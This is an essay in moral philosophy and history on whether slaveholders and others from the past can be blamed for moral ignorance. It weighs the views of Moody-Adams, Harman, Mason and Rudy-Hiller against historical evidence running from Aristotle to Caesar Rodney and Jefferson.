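Benson's first example is Aristotle, who investigated slavery even though he had every incentive to leave it alone. Most Greeks apparently thought that slavery was arbitrary and rested on force, but that no society could survive without it. Aristotle was not satisfied with this. He knew of objections to slavery, and he concluded that some kinds of it were natural and could therefore be just. Benson thinks it at least as likely that Aristotle was unable to see the wrong as that he clung to his view to protect his privileges. Aristotle never worked beside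 slaves and probably knew few well, and under slavery they had little chance to show a man like him how well they could reason. So Benson rejects Moody-Adams's claim that the truth would have been "easy to know" for anyone who had not chosen to ignore it.

This is the weaker of his two main cases. Aristotle reached a conclusion that suited slaveholders, and people who want a particular answer often argue for it at length and in good faith. Unlike the editor, Aristotle did not avoid the question, but his inquiry is poor evidence that he was unable to answer it correctly.

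Benson's other case is a Greek man, enslaved from birth, who partly accepts that slavery is legitimate. He also had reasons not to question it, since he had little to gain and may have been better off than most women. But it is hard to believe that he chose to stay ignorant of a wrong that other people were doing to him. His upbringing taught him to think of himself as another person's equipment. He could no doubt form the sentence "there are no slaves", but Benson distinguishes this from really imagining such a society. Aristotle once playfully described tools that would work by themselves and make slaves unnecessary, yet he came no closer to thinking that Greeks could do without slaves. To criticise slavery, the enslaved man would have had to see it as an arrangement that people had made and could discuss, when nearly everyone around him treated it as a necessity.

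Benson's cases suggest how to tell inability from refusal, though he gives no checklist. Refusal is more likely if the person gained from the practice and dealt directly with the people it harmed. Inability is more likely if he honestly tried to examine the practice, if his place in society hid the evidence from him, or if he could not think of the practice as something that people might change. Most of these signs suggest refusal in Rodney's case. He profited from slavery, bought and sold people by name, and dismissed the pleas that his brother passed on.

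Benson then argues that fairness matters more than ability. Even if the enslaved man could in theory have worked out that slavery was wrong, it would be unfair to expect it of him, and therefore unfair to blame him. Moody-Adams prefers to say that someone in such a difficult position is responsible but that people should forgive him. Benson thinks this confuses forgiving a person with blaming him less. People forgive a wrongdoer to restore relations with him, often after he has apologised. If they expected too much of him, he deserved less blame to begin with.

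Benson also has good answers to Moody-Adams's argument about culture. A man's ignorance may result from other people's choices, such as those of the people who raised him. People also keep customs going without meaning to. The enslaved man helped to keep slavery going by doing his work, but that is not evidence of whether he could see that it was wrong. Moody-Adams worries that excuses of this kind treat people as less than full persons. Benson replies that a culture may blind only some of its members, and may blind them about slavery without impairing the rest of their judgement. As for comforting self-deception, he points out that her own explanation can make people today smug about how much they can see.

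Benson shows that Moody-Adams claimed too much, but his best example is a victim of slavery, and people who defend historical figures usually need to excuse the slave owner. Botting (2015), in *Inabilities, excuses and exemptions*, would not generally excuse even an owner who was unable to see that slavery was wrong. Botting argues that people have responsibilities because they belong to a group and take part in what it does, whether or not their ignorance was their own fault.

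### Harman on caring too little

Elizabeth Harman, a Princeton philosopher whose views are very different from those of the relativist Gilbert Harman, blames people whom Moody-Adams's argument does not cover. Her objection to Rosen implies that these include people who thought carefully, listened to objections and were still wrong.

Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, begins her argument with a case of factual ignorance. A woman called Anne gives her sick husband poison that she has every reason to think is a cure. Anne is not to blame, either because she did not know that she was poisoning him or because she did not know that she was doing wrong. Rosen needs something like the second explanation, because he also wants to excuse people who know exactly what they are doing and think it is permissible. Harman points out that the first is enough, because there is nothing wrong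 with giving someone what you believe is a cure, and so nothing that Anne knew about her act counts against her. A slaveholder who thinks slavery is permissible still knows that he is holding people captive and making them work, so Anne's innocence gives us no reason to think that he is innocent.

The case for excusing moral ignorance often starts from an analogy with people like the surgeon who did not sterilise his saw. Harman's example shows that anyone who thinks moral ignorance excuses needs an argument other than this analogy, such as Benson's appeal to fairness, though it does not prove that moral ignorance never excuses.

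Harman also argues that doubt is no excuse. If Carla puts something in Daniel's coffee that she thinks is as likely to be poison as sugar, and he dies, she is plainly to blame. Harman applies this to moral doubt in her 2011 paper. A slaveholder who thought that slavery might well be wrong and carried on anyway cannot plead ignorance.

Harman's positive view, which builds on the work of the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, is that people are blameworthy when they act from too little concern for what matters morally. This means concern for things like whether other people suffer, which someone can lack even while badly wanting to do the right thing. Harman extends this to beliefs. If a man thinks it is fine to sell a child away from its mother, then in her view he already cares too little about them. He is to blame for the belief as well as for the sale, even if he formed the belief as carefully as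 anyone could ask.

One of Harman's examples is a member of a Mafia family who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. He has thought about morality a reasonable amount and believes that everyone should take care of his own, and that other people have fallen for a sentimental morality of loving everybody. Most people would blame him without hesitation. The philosopher William FitzPatrick tries to explain similar cases by finding a fault in how the person reached his views. He argues that a ruthless businessman like Mr Potter in the film *It's a Wonderful Life* must have been arrogant or lazy, because business ethics is not that hard. Harman thinks it is that hard, because plenty of businesspeople have argued these questions through with their critics and still come to the wrong conclusion.

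The Mafia killer is easier to blame than Rosen's Hittite lord, though, because the killer knows that other people condemn what he does. Harman uses the same principle to blame both men, but someone could blame the killer for dismissing objections he had heard and still excuse the lord, who had heard none.

Harman replies that it is bad luck to grow up with false moral views, and that people can be blameworthy through bad luck. A drunk driver who kills a child is unluckier than one who gets home safely, and she thinks he is also more to blame. She denies that the lord lacked evidence, since everyone's ordinary experience is evidence about how to treat people. She compares him to someone who believes a false mathematical claim on the word of a friend with a doctorate, but who remembers enough mathematics to disprove it with some thought.

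Mason agrees with Harman that people can be blameworthy without having made any mistake in how they form their beliefs. But she objects that even if the lord could have realised that slavery was wrong, it does not follow that he is to blame for not realising it. In her 2011 paper, Harman compares blameworthy people who made no such mistake to a parent who takes every reasonable precaution and still forgets to collect her child from school. Mason answers that we blame this parent only because we do not believe she took every precaution. In the later essay, Harman says that her view does not depend on whether people could have believed anything else, since the belief is itself a bad attitude. This avoids Mason's objection, but it means that Harman would blame someone who never had a chance of seeing the truth, which is exactly what defenders of the past find unfair.

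Harman imagines two men who campaign against same-sex marriage: Kurt does it out of conviction, while Louis knows it is wrong and does it for the money. She thinks that a gay man whose state will not let him marry may reasonably resent Kurt more, because Kurt also looks down on his relationship. If she is right, a sincere believer in slavery could deserve more blame than someone who thought it was wrong and kept slaves anyway. Fricker's two schoolmasters suggest the opposite, since she blames only the one who has realised that caning is brutal.

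The view also gives an odd result. Harman excuses a false moral belief if it comes from an innocent factual mistake. The Hittite lord makes no factual mistake, but an American slaveholder who believed that the people he held could not cope with freedom made one. If his mistake was innocent, Harman may have to blame him less than the lord. She would need an argument like Moody-Adams's to show that such a convenient mistake was not innocent.

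### Vices that a whole society can share

Rosen's example of an American father who in 1952 saved for his sons' education but not his daughters' poses a problem for Harman's view. Mason and Wilson suppose that the father loves his daughters and wants the best for them. His decision then need not show that he cares too little about them, because he is simply wrong about what girls can do and what they have a right to. Mason and Wilson argue that we should ask how he came to be wrong.

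Their answer is that people often become ignorant, or stay ignorant, through vice. They think a virtuous person has a strong, lasting desire for something good, which does not give way whenever it conflicts with something else he wants. A person has a vice if he wants something bad or, more commonly, if his desire for something good is too weak. They call it a moral-epistemic vice to care too little both about the truth and about fairness or other people's welfare. Their example, taken from FitzPatrick, is President George W. Bush, whom even friendly sources described as unusually incurious and certain of himself.

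Mason and Wilson think that two groups of these vices may be widespread. People with vices of arrogance want to think well of themselves, and so cannot admit that their deepest convictions might be mistaken. People with vices of laziness want to stay comfortable. It is more comfortable to believe that criminals are bad by nature than that an unequal society produced them, especially for those who benefit from the inequality. Agreeing with one's neighbours is also comfortable. Mason and Wilson cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave what they believed were powerful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They obeyed much less often when they saw others refuse.

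On this view, sharing a vice with everyone else does not excuse it. People often say that nobody could reasonably expect an ancient Greek to condemn slavery. This could mean that few Greeks would have condemned it, or that it would be wrong to demand that they do so, and the first does not establish the second. Similarly, most rich people may be failing in their duties to the poor, but their number does not excuse them. The same issue arises in the Bible, which calls Noah "blameless among his contemporaries". In *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*, Arpaly notes that interpreters have struggled to decide whether he was really righteous, given how terrible his contemporaries supposedly were.

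Difficulty is a better excuse, but Mason and Wilson doubt that it settles much. If a person had no evidence that a practice was wrong, we can infer little about his character from his ignorance. If he had plenty, vice is a likely explanation for his ignorance. People disagree about the cases in which there was some evidence but custom obscured it. Most people would have found the truth hard to see in those cases, but a vice may have been part of the reason. An incurious president, for example, has trouble learning that he is wrong because he is incurious, and that hardly excuses him. Mason and Wilson add that if some people in a society did see the truth, perhaps the others missed it because they cared about different things.

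Perhaps they did, but people in the same society also had different parents and met different people. A Quaker child in Pennsylvania needed much less curiosity to question slavery than a planter's son in Delaware. Mason and Wilson claim only that shared ignorance *may* come from vice, and it is hard to claim more without knowing about particular people. They also risk seeing vice everywhere. They suggest that even people who accept their oppressors' view of them may do so out of laziness, although they grant that this affects how we should blame them. Laziness seems a poor explanation of what Benson's enslaved Greek believed.

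### Mason's hard cases

Mason's 2015 paper discusses several people on whom these arguments lead to different verdicts. They include the ancient slaveholder, the 1952 father, JoJo (the dictator's son), and what she calls moral outliers, people with ordinary upbringings who see nothing wrong with causing great suffering for money or power. The table gives the verdicts on each person, assuming he sincerely thinks he is doing nothing wrong. The philosophers themselves give only some of these verdicts, and their arguments imply the rest.

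| Person | Moody-Adams | Harman | Mason and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient slaveholder | To blame if he avoided the question, as she thinks slaveholders did | To blame, because he knew what he was doing to people | To blame if arrogance or laziness kept him ignorant |
| 1952 father | To blame if he had some idea that he was being unfair and avoided thinking about it | To blame, because his belief is itself a failure to care enough about his daughter | To blame if he accepted his belief out of vice, even though he loves her |
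| JoJo | To blame only if he turned down chances to learn better | To blame, though unlucky to have become such a person | Less clearly to blame, if his upbringing hid the evidence from him |
| Moral outlier | Not to blame on her grounds, if he avoided nothing | To blame | Probably to blame, since he had plenty of evidence |

Mason thinks that we blame people in two ways. We give ordinary blame to people who know at some level that they are doing wrong, and objective blame to people who do not know it but whose actions show a bad will. We condemn the second group from a distance, without expecting them to make amends, and we blame them less if their upbringing damaged them, because we begin to see them more as victims. The moral outlier therefore gets full objective blame. JoJo gets less, and so does Robert Harris, a real man who murdered two people without remorse after a horrific childhood.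 The slaveholder and the father deserve ordinary blame for whatever they half knew was wrong and some objective blame for the rest, although Mason softens this because they were products of their time.

This probably matches most people's reactions better than any one column of the table, but it is not clear why she judges the slaveholder less harshly. Harris's childhood did him obvious harm, whereas most slaveholders had ordinary childhoods. If growing up in a bad society is enough to damage someone, very few people are undamaged. Mason says that some histories damage people and others do not, but she postpones a full account. She also says that we would blame moral outliers less if we discovered that a genetic mutation had made them what they are. This is awkward for historians, because a biographer who finds out what made a man cruel may also reduce his guilt.

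### Rudy-Hiller's defence of the excuse

Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *Moral ignorance and the social nature of responsible agency*, defends the excuse against Moody-Adams, Harman and Mason. He thinks the capacity to recognise moral reasons is more like a skill, which people develop through training, and that a society trains its members to notice some wrongs and overlook others. Many philosophers think instead that people have this capacity on their own and that society can only make it harder to use. If Rudy-Hiller is right, a slaveholder may not be failing to use an ability he has, because his society may never have fully developed it in him.

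Everyone may agree that it is wrong to harm people without good reason, but they still have to learn which reasons are good and whose suffering counts. The philosopher Barbara Herman calls the guidelines that teach them this "rules of moral salience". Someone may know all the facts about factory farming, for example, and see nothing wrong with it until he starts to think that animals' suffering matters. He is unlikely to do that without critics who offer another way of looking at the practice.

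Rudy-Hiller's main example of a society failing to teach people to see a wrong is sexual harassment. Before the term existed, men who made unwelcome advances to women at work often thought of it as harmless flirting. Even the women didn't properly understand what the men were doing to them. Recognizing these acts as a serious wrong was a real discovery, and Rudy-Hiller objects that Moody-Adams treats such discoveries as people merely admitting what they had known all along.

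But the example does little to excuse the men. Some of the women said no, and a man does not need the concept of sexual harassment to understand a refusal. Harman would say that he ignored it because he cared too little about what the woman wanted. The missing concept is a better excuse for bystanders, who may have been unable to see that many separate incidents were part of the same wrong.

Rudy-Hiller cites research on the culture of honour in the American South by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) to show how deeply a society can shape people. In their experiments, an accomplice bumped into college students in a hallway and called them an "asshole". Southern students were much more likely than northern ones to get angry, behave aggressively afterwards and give a violent ending to a story about an insulted man. Their saliva also contained more cortisol and testosterone,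 hormones associated with stress and aggression. This is good evidence that upbringing affects what people notice and how they feel about it, but weaker evidence that it limits what they can understand, since a southerner who gets angry at an insult may still know that he should not kill anyone over it.

Rudy-Hiller's strongest argument, like Benson's, is about fairness. He thinks people deserve blame only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, and it is not enough that the right thought could have occurred to them. A bank clerk with a gun to his head could refuse to open the safe, but we excuse him for opening it because he had no fair chance to refuse. Rudy-Hiller accepts that a morally ignorant act can show that someone is a bad person, but denies that this alone makes the person blameworthy. He compares blaming people who could not reasonably have known better to strict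 liability, which allows courts to punish people who were not at fault.

He concedes that morally ignorant people often show ill will, which strict liability does not require. This is a large concession, because ill will is roughly what Harman and Mason think makes such people blameworthy. The comparison with punishment is also weaker when the person is dead, since blame can no longer harm them.

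Rudy-Hiller does not excuse everyone. He holds that the better someone's opportunity to see a wrong, the more blame they deserve. He thinks that a British slaveholder in the nineteenth century had a fairer chance to see the wrong than one in the eighteenth, because a powerful movement was by then campaigning for abolition. It is harder to say how good an opportunity has to be for blame to be fair. Following Manuel Vargas, he suggests that the purpose of blame is to make people better at recognising moral reasons, and that someone had a fair opportunity if treating him as blameworthy serves this purpose at least as well as the alternatives. This is a strange test for a dead slaveholder, because nothing that blame achieves today can affect whether Rodney had a fair chance to see that it was wrong to buy Jude and her children in 1767.

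### What each side must show about a real person

A critic who follows Moody-Adams has to find signs that the person avoided the question, for example by refusing to read a pamphlet or stopping conversations that turned to slavery. Evidence that he profited from slavery helps, but it shows only a motive. Critics who follow Mason and Wilson need evidence that he failed to see the wrong because he was arrogant or complacent, but they don't need to show that he decided to look away. The best evidence would be a comparison with someone of similar upbringing and interests who did see it. Rodney's neighbour John Dickinson is one possible comparison, because he held slaves and still drafted an abolition law, but he may have come under influences that Rodney did not.

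Harman has to show much less, only that the person knew what he was doing and was not acting on an innocent mistake of fact. The 1767 bill of sale and Rodney's reply to his brother are strong evidence that he knew what he was doing. If Harman is right about blame, it doesn't matter how many of his neighbours agreed with him.

Someone who wants to excuse Rodney on Benson's or Rudy-Hiller's grounds has to show more than that slavery was common. Rudy-Hiller suggests asking whether people had the words to describe the harm, how often the person encountered criticism of the practice and how strong any movement against it was. He also asks how much the law and the person's social position hid the wrong from him. Some of the answers may well support excusing Rodney, since he grew up in a slaveholding family and Delaware law allowed him to buy people. But his defenders would also have to explain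 why his brother's letter did not give him a fair opportunity to see that selling the people on his farms was wrong.

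## Whether slaveholders could have known that slavery was wrong

Slaveholders and the people around them left much evidence about what they knew, and the evidence differs by period. Athenians of Aristotle's day had heard some objections to slavery, and Virginians of 1810 had heard many that their great-grandfathers had not.

### Greek doubts about slavery

Much of the evidence that some Greeks doubted slavery comes from Aristotle, who tried to answer them. In *The Politics*, he reports that some people thought the difference between slave and free existed only by law, and that a master's rule was therefore unjust. He says many jurists also objected to the rule that captives in war belong to the victors, because they detested the idea that one man should be another's slave merely because the other was stronger. So an educated Athenian could have come across the idea that slavery might be wrong,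 which never occurred to Rosen's Hittite lord.

It is hard to tell how common such opinions were. The classicist Bernard Knox, reviewing Bernard Williams's *Shame and Necessity* (1993) in The New York Review of Books, calls Aristotle's opponents a large majority of the Greeks. Spencer McDaniel, in Tales of Times Forgotten's *Should We Judge Historical Figures by Contemporary Standards?*, calls them a tiny minority. They are probably counting different people. Most Greeks seem to have agreed that slavery rested on force and bad luck, and *Greek slavery from domination to property and back again* likewise describes Aristotle's theory of natural slaves as a minority view. Far fewer went on to say that slavery was unjust. The orator Alcidamas came close when he said that nature had made no one a slave, though he was defending the Messenians, Greeks whom other Greeks had enslaved.

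Williams tried to explain why so few took the second step. Like Benson, he held that most Greeks accepted slavery as necessary but did not think it just. They could not imagine a citizen's life, with its leisure for the assembly, the courts and the gymnasium, without slaves to do the work. They hoped they would never be enslaved, and otherwise did not consider whether slavery was just. Philobiblon's *A moral test* quotes a line from the book that nobody is born a slave by nature and that chance enslaves the body.

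If Williams is right, the Greeks knew that slavery was brutal and arbitrary, and they had the idea of injustice, but they saw no point in applying it to slavery. The usual excuse, that they had examined slavery and sincerely found it permissible, would then be mistaken. Gisela Striker, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, notes that this leaves room for the charge of bad faith, which is close to Moody-Adams's view of the Greeks.

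Even Aristotle's defence of slavery should have worried slaveholders. He admits that nature often fails to distinguish slaves from free people and that some actual slaves are not slaves by nature, so by his own account some masters were holding people who ought to have been free. Athenian buyers do not seem to have checked whether the people they bought were slaves by nature. Knox describes an inscription recording an auction of 45 slaves in 414 BC. Of the 35 whose origin it gives, only three had grown up as slaves in a Greek household. Most of the others came from places like Thrace and Caria, and many had presumably once been free.

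### Whether anyone could imagine doing without slaves

Athenian comic poets imagined a world without slaves as a joke. Athenaeus, in *The Deipnosophistae*, a compilation of dinner conversation from around AD 200, quotes a play by Crates in which someone asks whether an old man will have to wait on himself. Another character promises that the table will come when called and the fish will turn itself over and add its own salt. The joke shows that Athenians could imagine life without slaves, but it also suggests that they considered it a fantasy.

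Pherecrates, another comic poet, was more realistic. He wrote that in the old days nobody had slaves, and that women did all the housework and ground the corn at dawn. The historian Timaeus claimed that the Locrians and Phocians had traditionally not bought slaves, and that when a Phocian named Mnason acquired a thousand, his neighbours resented him for taking away citizens' livelihoods. Other ancient writers disputed this, but Greeks could still discuss a Greek community that had managed without bought slaves. The Phocians' complaint, as Timaeus tells it, was about jobs for citizens, not justice to slaves.

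The clearest ancient examples of people rejecting slavery are Jewish and date from after classical Athens. Gaetano (2025) reprints two passages by Philo of Alexandria, a philosopher of the first century AD. Philo says that the Essenes, a community of more than four thousand, had no slaves and condemned masters as unjust and impious, because nature had borne everyone equally, like a mother. He also says that free men waited at table among the Therapeutae, who thought owning servants was against nature. Scholars debate how accurate he is. Even if he is right, these were ascetics who had given up wealth, and an Athenian might have said that their way of life showed that civilised life required slaves.

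McDaniel points out that no surviving Greek text records a realistic plan for abolishing slavery. This seems a good excuse for an Athenian who did not campaign against slavery, but a much poorer one for how he treated particular people. Greeks often freed individual slaves, which did not require reorganizing Athens. Nor did anyone have to lease slaves to the silver mines at Laurion, where they crawled through galleries a metre high and worked ten-hour shifts. Nicias, a statesman whom Thucydides praised for his virtue, leased out a thousand slaves there. He was rich enough to do without the income, even if Athens needed the silver.

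Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, attacked slavery in his fourth homily on Ecclesiastes around AD 380, some seven hundred years after Aristotle. Hart (2009), in *The ‘Whole Humanity’*, knows of no other surviving ancient text that condemns slavery so unequivocally. Gregory is commenting on a verse in which the speaker lists the slaves he has bought. Breedlove and Fogleman (2024), in *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*, find three main premises in his argument: human beings share one nature, that nature is free, and God made them rulers over animals and not over one another. Pearse (2019) reprints the passage in *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery*. "How many obols did you reckon the equivalent of the likeness of God?" Gregory asks, an obol being a small coin. He also asks what the owner would have left to prove his title if worms ate the contract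 of sale. Master and slave, he says, breathe the same air, have the same guts and turn to the same dust.

Scholars disagree about what Gregory was trying to do. Pearse thinks the sermon was not abolitionist, because it does not call for an end to slavery. Huffmaster (2019) reads it as a theological statement about God's authority, with slavery as a foil. Others think Gregory was mainly attacking the owner's pride, but Breedlove and Fogleman answer that this underplays what he says about freedom. The dispute matters more to the history of abolition than it does here, because someone who says that slavery overturns God's law has seen that it is wrong, whether or not he wants to abolish it.

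An Athenian had never heard that human beings were made in the image of God, so he could not have made that half of Gregory's argument. But he could have seen that masters and slaves breathe the same air, need food and have the same guts. Gregory's own congregation is harder to excuse, because they had read Genesis and heard his sermon.

### The Quakers from 1688 to 1776

The Germantown Quakers applied the golden rule directly to slavery. According to the *Transcription of Germantown Friends' Protest Against Slavery, 1688*, they began by asking whether any reader would like to be sold or made a slave for life. They recalled how passengers at sea feared capture by Turks, and said it was worse for Christians to enslave people. Bryn Mawr College's *Protest, 1688* quotes their argument that people who think stealing is wrong should not buy stolen goods, let alone stolen men. Quakers were pacifists,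 yet in the text published by the National Park Service the protesters ask whether the slaves do not have "as much right to fight for their freedom" as their masters have to keep them. If Christians really were at liberty to keep slaves, the protesters wanted someone to explain it to them.

The local monthly meeting passed the 1688 Germantown Quaker protest against slavery to the quarterly meeting. The quarterly meeting found it "a thing of too great a weight" to decide and sent the protesters on to the yearly meeting, which declined to give a judgement. The Quakers would hardly have called the matter weighty if they could not see a moral problem. But this is evidence only about those who read the protest. It then sat in their files, almost forgotten, until 1844, so it could not have taught slaveholders in Virginia that slavery was wrong.

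Benjamin Lay, an English Quaker, made sure that people heard his objections to slavery. He had seen starving slaves while keeping a shop in Barbados. After moving to Pennsylvania, he refused to use anything that slaves had produced, and in 1737 he published a book calling all slave-keepers apostates. The following year he stood up at the yearly meeting in New Jersey, declared that God would punish people who enslaved their fellow creatures, and ran a sword through a hollow book in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice. The juice splashed the people sitting near him, and the Quakers disowned him.

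The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the region's main Quaker body, changed its rules slowly. In 1696 it advised members to stop importing slaves. In 1758 it barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and sent visitors to persuade owners to free the people they held. Lay, by then an old man, reportedly said he could die in peace. In 1774 the meeting made buying or selling slaves grounds for expulsion, and in 1776 it told local meetings to disown members who would not free their slaves.

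That was 88 years after Germantown, in a small church that already taught that God's light was in everyone. Defenders of slaveholders can fairly cite the delay as evidence that the truth was not obvious, but money seems to have had at least as much to do with it as ignorance did. Many leading Quakers in the early decades owned slaves, while the men at Germantown were mostly craftsmen who did not.

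### Jefferson and Edward Coles

Thomas Jefferson already knew that slavery was wrong. McDaniel collects some of his descriptions of it, including "moral depravity" and "abominable crime". Yet he held slaves all his adult life and freed only a few. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free Black astronomer and almanac writer, quoted the Declaration of Independence to him and accused him of the crime he professed to detest in others. Jefferson sent a polite and vague reply.

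In July 1814 Edward Coles, a young Virginian who had inherited slaves and worked as President Madison's private secretary, asked Jefferson to lead a plan for gradual emancipation. Jefferson replied in August that justice was on the slaves' side, and that it was a reproach to Virginians that the slaves' cause had been pleaded so long in vain. But he was 71 and said that this was work for the young. He also urged Coles to stay in Virginia and to keep, feed, clothe and protect his slaves. Coles answered that Benjamin Franklin had been active in public affairs at a greater age. In 1819 Coles set out for Illinois with the people he held, freed them on the way, and gave land to each family.

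Other slaveholders had freed people before Coles did. Robert Carter, one of the richest planters in Virginia, signed a deed in 1791 that freed more than 450 people in stages. George Washington's will provided for the freedom of the 123 people he owned outright. Both men came from Jefferson's class and had as much to lose, so they are better evidence of what he could have done than Quaker weavers are. Jefferson's position was worse in one way, because he was deeply in debt and his creditors had a claim on the people he held, but he had run up much of that debt through his own spending.

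Jefferson also defended delay with a factual claim, telling Coles that slavery had made people "as incapable as children of taking care of themselves". *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* (Jorati 2024) shows where this kind of claim came from. Defenders of slavery argued that it was permissible to enslave Black people because they lacked some natural ability. The Quaker John Woolman replied in 1754 that white people would look no better if they and their ancestors had lived in constant servitude without books or good company. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, added in 1774 that people living free in Africa were not inferior to Europeans. But replying as Woolman did meant accepting that slavery had damaged people, and, as Jorati points out, opponents of immediate emancipation could use that damage as a reason to wait. A Virginian who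 honestly believed that slavery had done this damage had some excuse for going slowly, but none for living off the labour of the people he said he was protecting.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Defense of Slavery* (2019) notes that American slaveholders reused much of Aristotle's case, including the claims that slavery gave an aristocracy its leisure and was good for the slaves. Most Greeks had not made such arguments. People who defend a practice have usually heard someone attack it, so Aristotle and the American slaveholders had probably heard objections to slavery.

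### Why so many people disapproved and did nothing

Another essay in The New York Review of Books asks why, if slavery had troubled European thinkers since Aristotle, nobody began to organise against it until the 1770s. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown addresses this question for Britain in *Moral Capital* (2006). He shows that by the middle of the eighteenth century many people in Britain disliked slavery, but few did anything about it because they regarded it as a regrettable fact about distant colonies on which the empire's wealth depended. Before they would act, they had to think that slavery was their responsibility and that ending it was feasible, and they needed a reason to put it ahead of other causes.

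Brown argues that the American Revolution supplied much of the missing motive to campaign against slavery. The colonists complained that Britain was enslaving them, and British writers asked why slave-drivers were complaining about liberty. Americans in turn blamed Britain for the slave trade. Each side found that opposing slavery made it look virtuous, which is what Brown means by moral capital. After Britain lost the war, people who wanted to restore the country's reputation, or their own, could try to do so by opposing slavery. A committee to abolish the slave trade met in London in 1787 and soon had a national campaign.

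If Brown is right, people's inaction does not show that they didn't know slavery was wrong. Many knew but thought that nothing could be done, much as Williams says of the Greeks. That belief excuses less than ignorance would. One man in Bristol could not end the slave trade in 1750, and it would be harsh to blame him for failing to, but he could decline to invest in a slave ship. Brown's account explains why there was no movement against slavery, but people could refuse to buy slaves without one.

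### What enslaved people said and did

After the Spartans built a fort near Athens in 413 BC, twenty thousand slaves fled to it over the following years, many of them probably from the mines. Athenaeus mentions a later revolt in which miners killed their overseers and plundered the countryside. He also tells of Drimacus, who led a band of runaways on the island of Chios and made a treaty with the masters. Drimacus kept any fugitive who had suffered something irreparable and sent the others back. If the story is true, even a rebel leader could accept slavery in general while objecting to what it did to some people, so running away does not prove that a slave condemned slavery itself.

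Some enslaved people in America condemned slavery. In 1723 a group in Virginia wrote to the Bishop of London asking him to release them from cruel bondage. They did not sign the letter because they thought their masters would hang them. Enslaved people in Massachusetts petitioned the legislature for their freedom in the 1770s, and one petition of 1777 claimed it as a natural right. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published his life story in London in 1789. In 1800 a blacksmith named Gabriel planned a rising near Richmond, and the authorities hanged him and about 25 others. Jefferson warned the governor of Virginia against further executions, saying the world could not lose sight of "the rights of the two parties".

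The phrase "the standards of the time" usually leaves all these people out. One reason is that few records come from enslaved people. Forsdyke observes in *Slaves and Slavery in Ancient Greece* that most of the Greek evidence comes from slave-owners, and the unsigned letter of 1723 shows why enslaved Virginians wrote so little down. Another reason is that people who use the phrase are usually defending someone, and they look for the opinions of men like him.

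How much to blame a planter depends partly on which ideas could have reached him, and he may never have read Olaudah Equiano. But he could learn of objections to slavery from the people enslaved on his own land. In 1769, Thomas Jefferson advertised a reward in the *Virginia Gazette* for Sandy, a shoemaker who had run away from him. A slaveholder might think such people were wrong to object, but he could not think that everyone accepted slavery.

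### From "some saw it" to "everyone should have seen it"

Critics of historical figures often argue that because dissenters such as Benjamin Lay saw that slavery was wrong, their contemporaries could and should have seen it too. This argument is too hasty, because it might have been possible but very hard to see that slavery was wrong, and people who did see it might still have had much to lose by acting on it.

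A dissenter shows that someone with his experience and ideas could recognize that slavery was wrong. Because Coles was himself a Virginian who inherited slaves, we can learn a lot from his example about what others in that position could have known. We can learn little from Gregory's sermon about Aristotle's contemporaries, whose experience and ideas were different from his.

How hard it was to recognize that slavery was wrong depended partly on how far a person had to move from what he already believed. To accept the Germantown argument, he needed only to believe in the golden rule and dislike theft. That makes the argument easy to follow, but people raised with a custom may never think to apply such a rule to it.

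The losses people faced for acting against slavery matter mainly to how we judge their actions. Benjamin Lay lost his place among the Quakers for his attacks on slavery, and it would be too much to demand that of everyone. But losing the income from slaves' work was a poor excuse for a planter not to free them, because he had no right to that income.

What we can fairly expect of someone depends on all three and on what we are asking him to do. Campaigning against slavery is far harder than freeing one person, and freeing a person is harder than not buying her, so a man can have a good excuse for not campaigning but none for buying someone.

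An Athenian of Aristotle's day who kept a slave or two at home did wrong, but he is only slightly to blame. He could have heard that slavery was unjust, and he knew that it was terrible for the slave. But few people concluded that it was wrong, no society he knew well did without it, and he would have needed unusual independence to reject it on his own. He is much more to blame if he was cruel to his slaves or sent them to the silver mines at Laurion, because he needed no new idea to see that this was wrong.

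A Virginian slaveholder of 1700 had a weaker excuse than people tend to assume. Few of his neighbours would have told him that slavery was wrong, and the pamphlet that the Boston judge Samuel Sewall published against it that year probably never reached him. A law of 1691 also required him to pay for anyone he freed to leave the colony. But he could not say that slavery was necessary, or even that it was an old custom in Virginia. Planters had grown tobacco for decades mainly with English servants, who were often miserable but went free after some years, and they were only now turning to enslaved Africans in large numbers. He also knew that the question had come up, since the colony had passed a law in 1667 declaring that baptism did not free a slave. He deserves substantial blame for buying people, though less than his descendants.

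By 1810 a Virginian who still bought people had hardly any excuse left. He could consider the Declaration of Independence, two generations of antislavery writing, Gabriel's conspiracy and the roughly thirty thousand free Black people living in the state. His best defence for keeping people he already held was a law of 1806 that required anyone he freed to leave Virginia within a year, which could mean leaving behind a husband or wife who belonged to someone else. That might have justified delaying a particular person's freedom if she asked him to, but not continuing to profit from her work or selling her children.

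Caesar Rodney, who bought Jude in 1767, falls between the two Virginians, nearer to the second. By then Woolman's essay had been in print for thirteen years, and the Quaker meeting that in 1758 had acted against buying slaves included Quakers in Delaware.

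## How to find out which rules a past society lived by

Whether Caesar Rodney lived up to the norms of his time is a historical question about the eighteenth century, and people can get the answer wrong. The norms around slavery are fairly easy to study because its critics and defenders argued in print for decades. For most other practices there is much less evidence, and someone who appeals to "the norms of the time" may know only that several other people did the same thing.

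### Six kinds of norm

The phrase "the moral standards of their own time" can also refer to quite different things. In Britain and the United States around 1800, for example, these conflicted over duelling.

| Kind of norm | Duelling around 1800 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written law | In Britain, killing a man in a duel was murder | Courts may not enforce it |
| Official instructions | The British army forbade officers to send or accept challenges | Superiors may ignore disobedience, or even expect it |
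| Professed ideals | Clergymen condemned duelling, while gentlemen professed a code of honour that could require it | People may hold conflicting ideals, or fail to live by them |
| Common practice | William Pitt fought a duel in 1798 while he was prime minister, but most men never fought one | People often do what they think is wrong |
| What people punished | Juries seldom convicted a man of murder after a fair fight, and officers could drive out a colleague who refused a challenge | It depends on who has the power to punish |
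| Private opinion | Alexander Hamilton wrote that he was morally opposed to duelling, shortly before Aaron Burr killed him in a duel in 1804 | Few people write it down |

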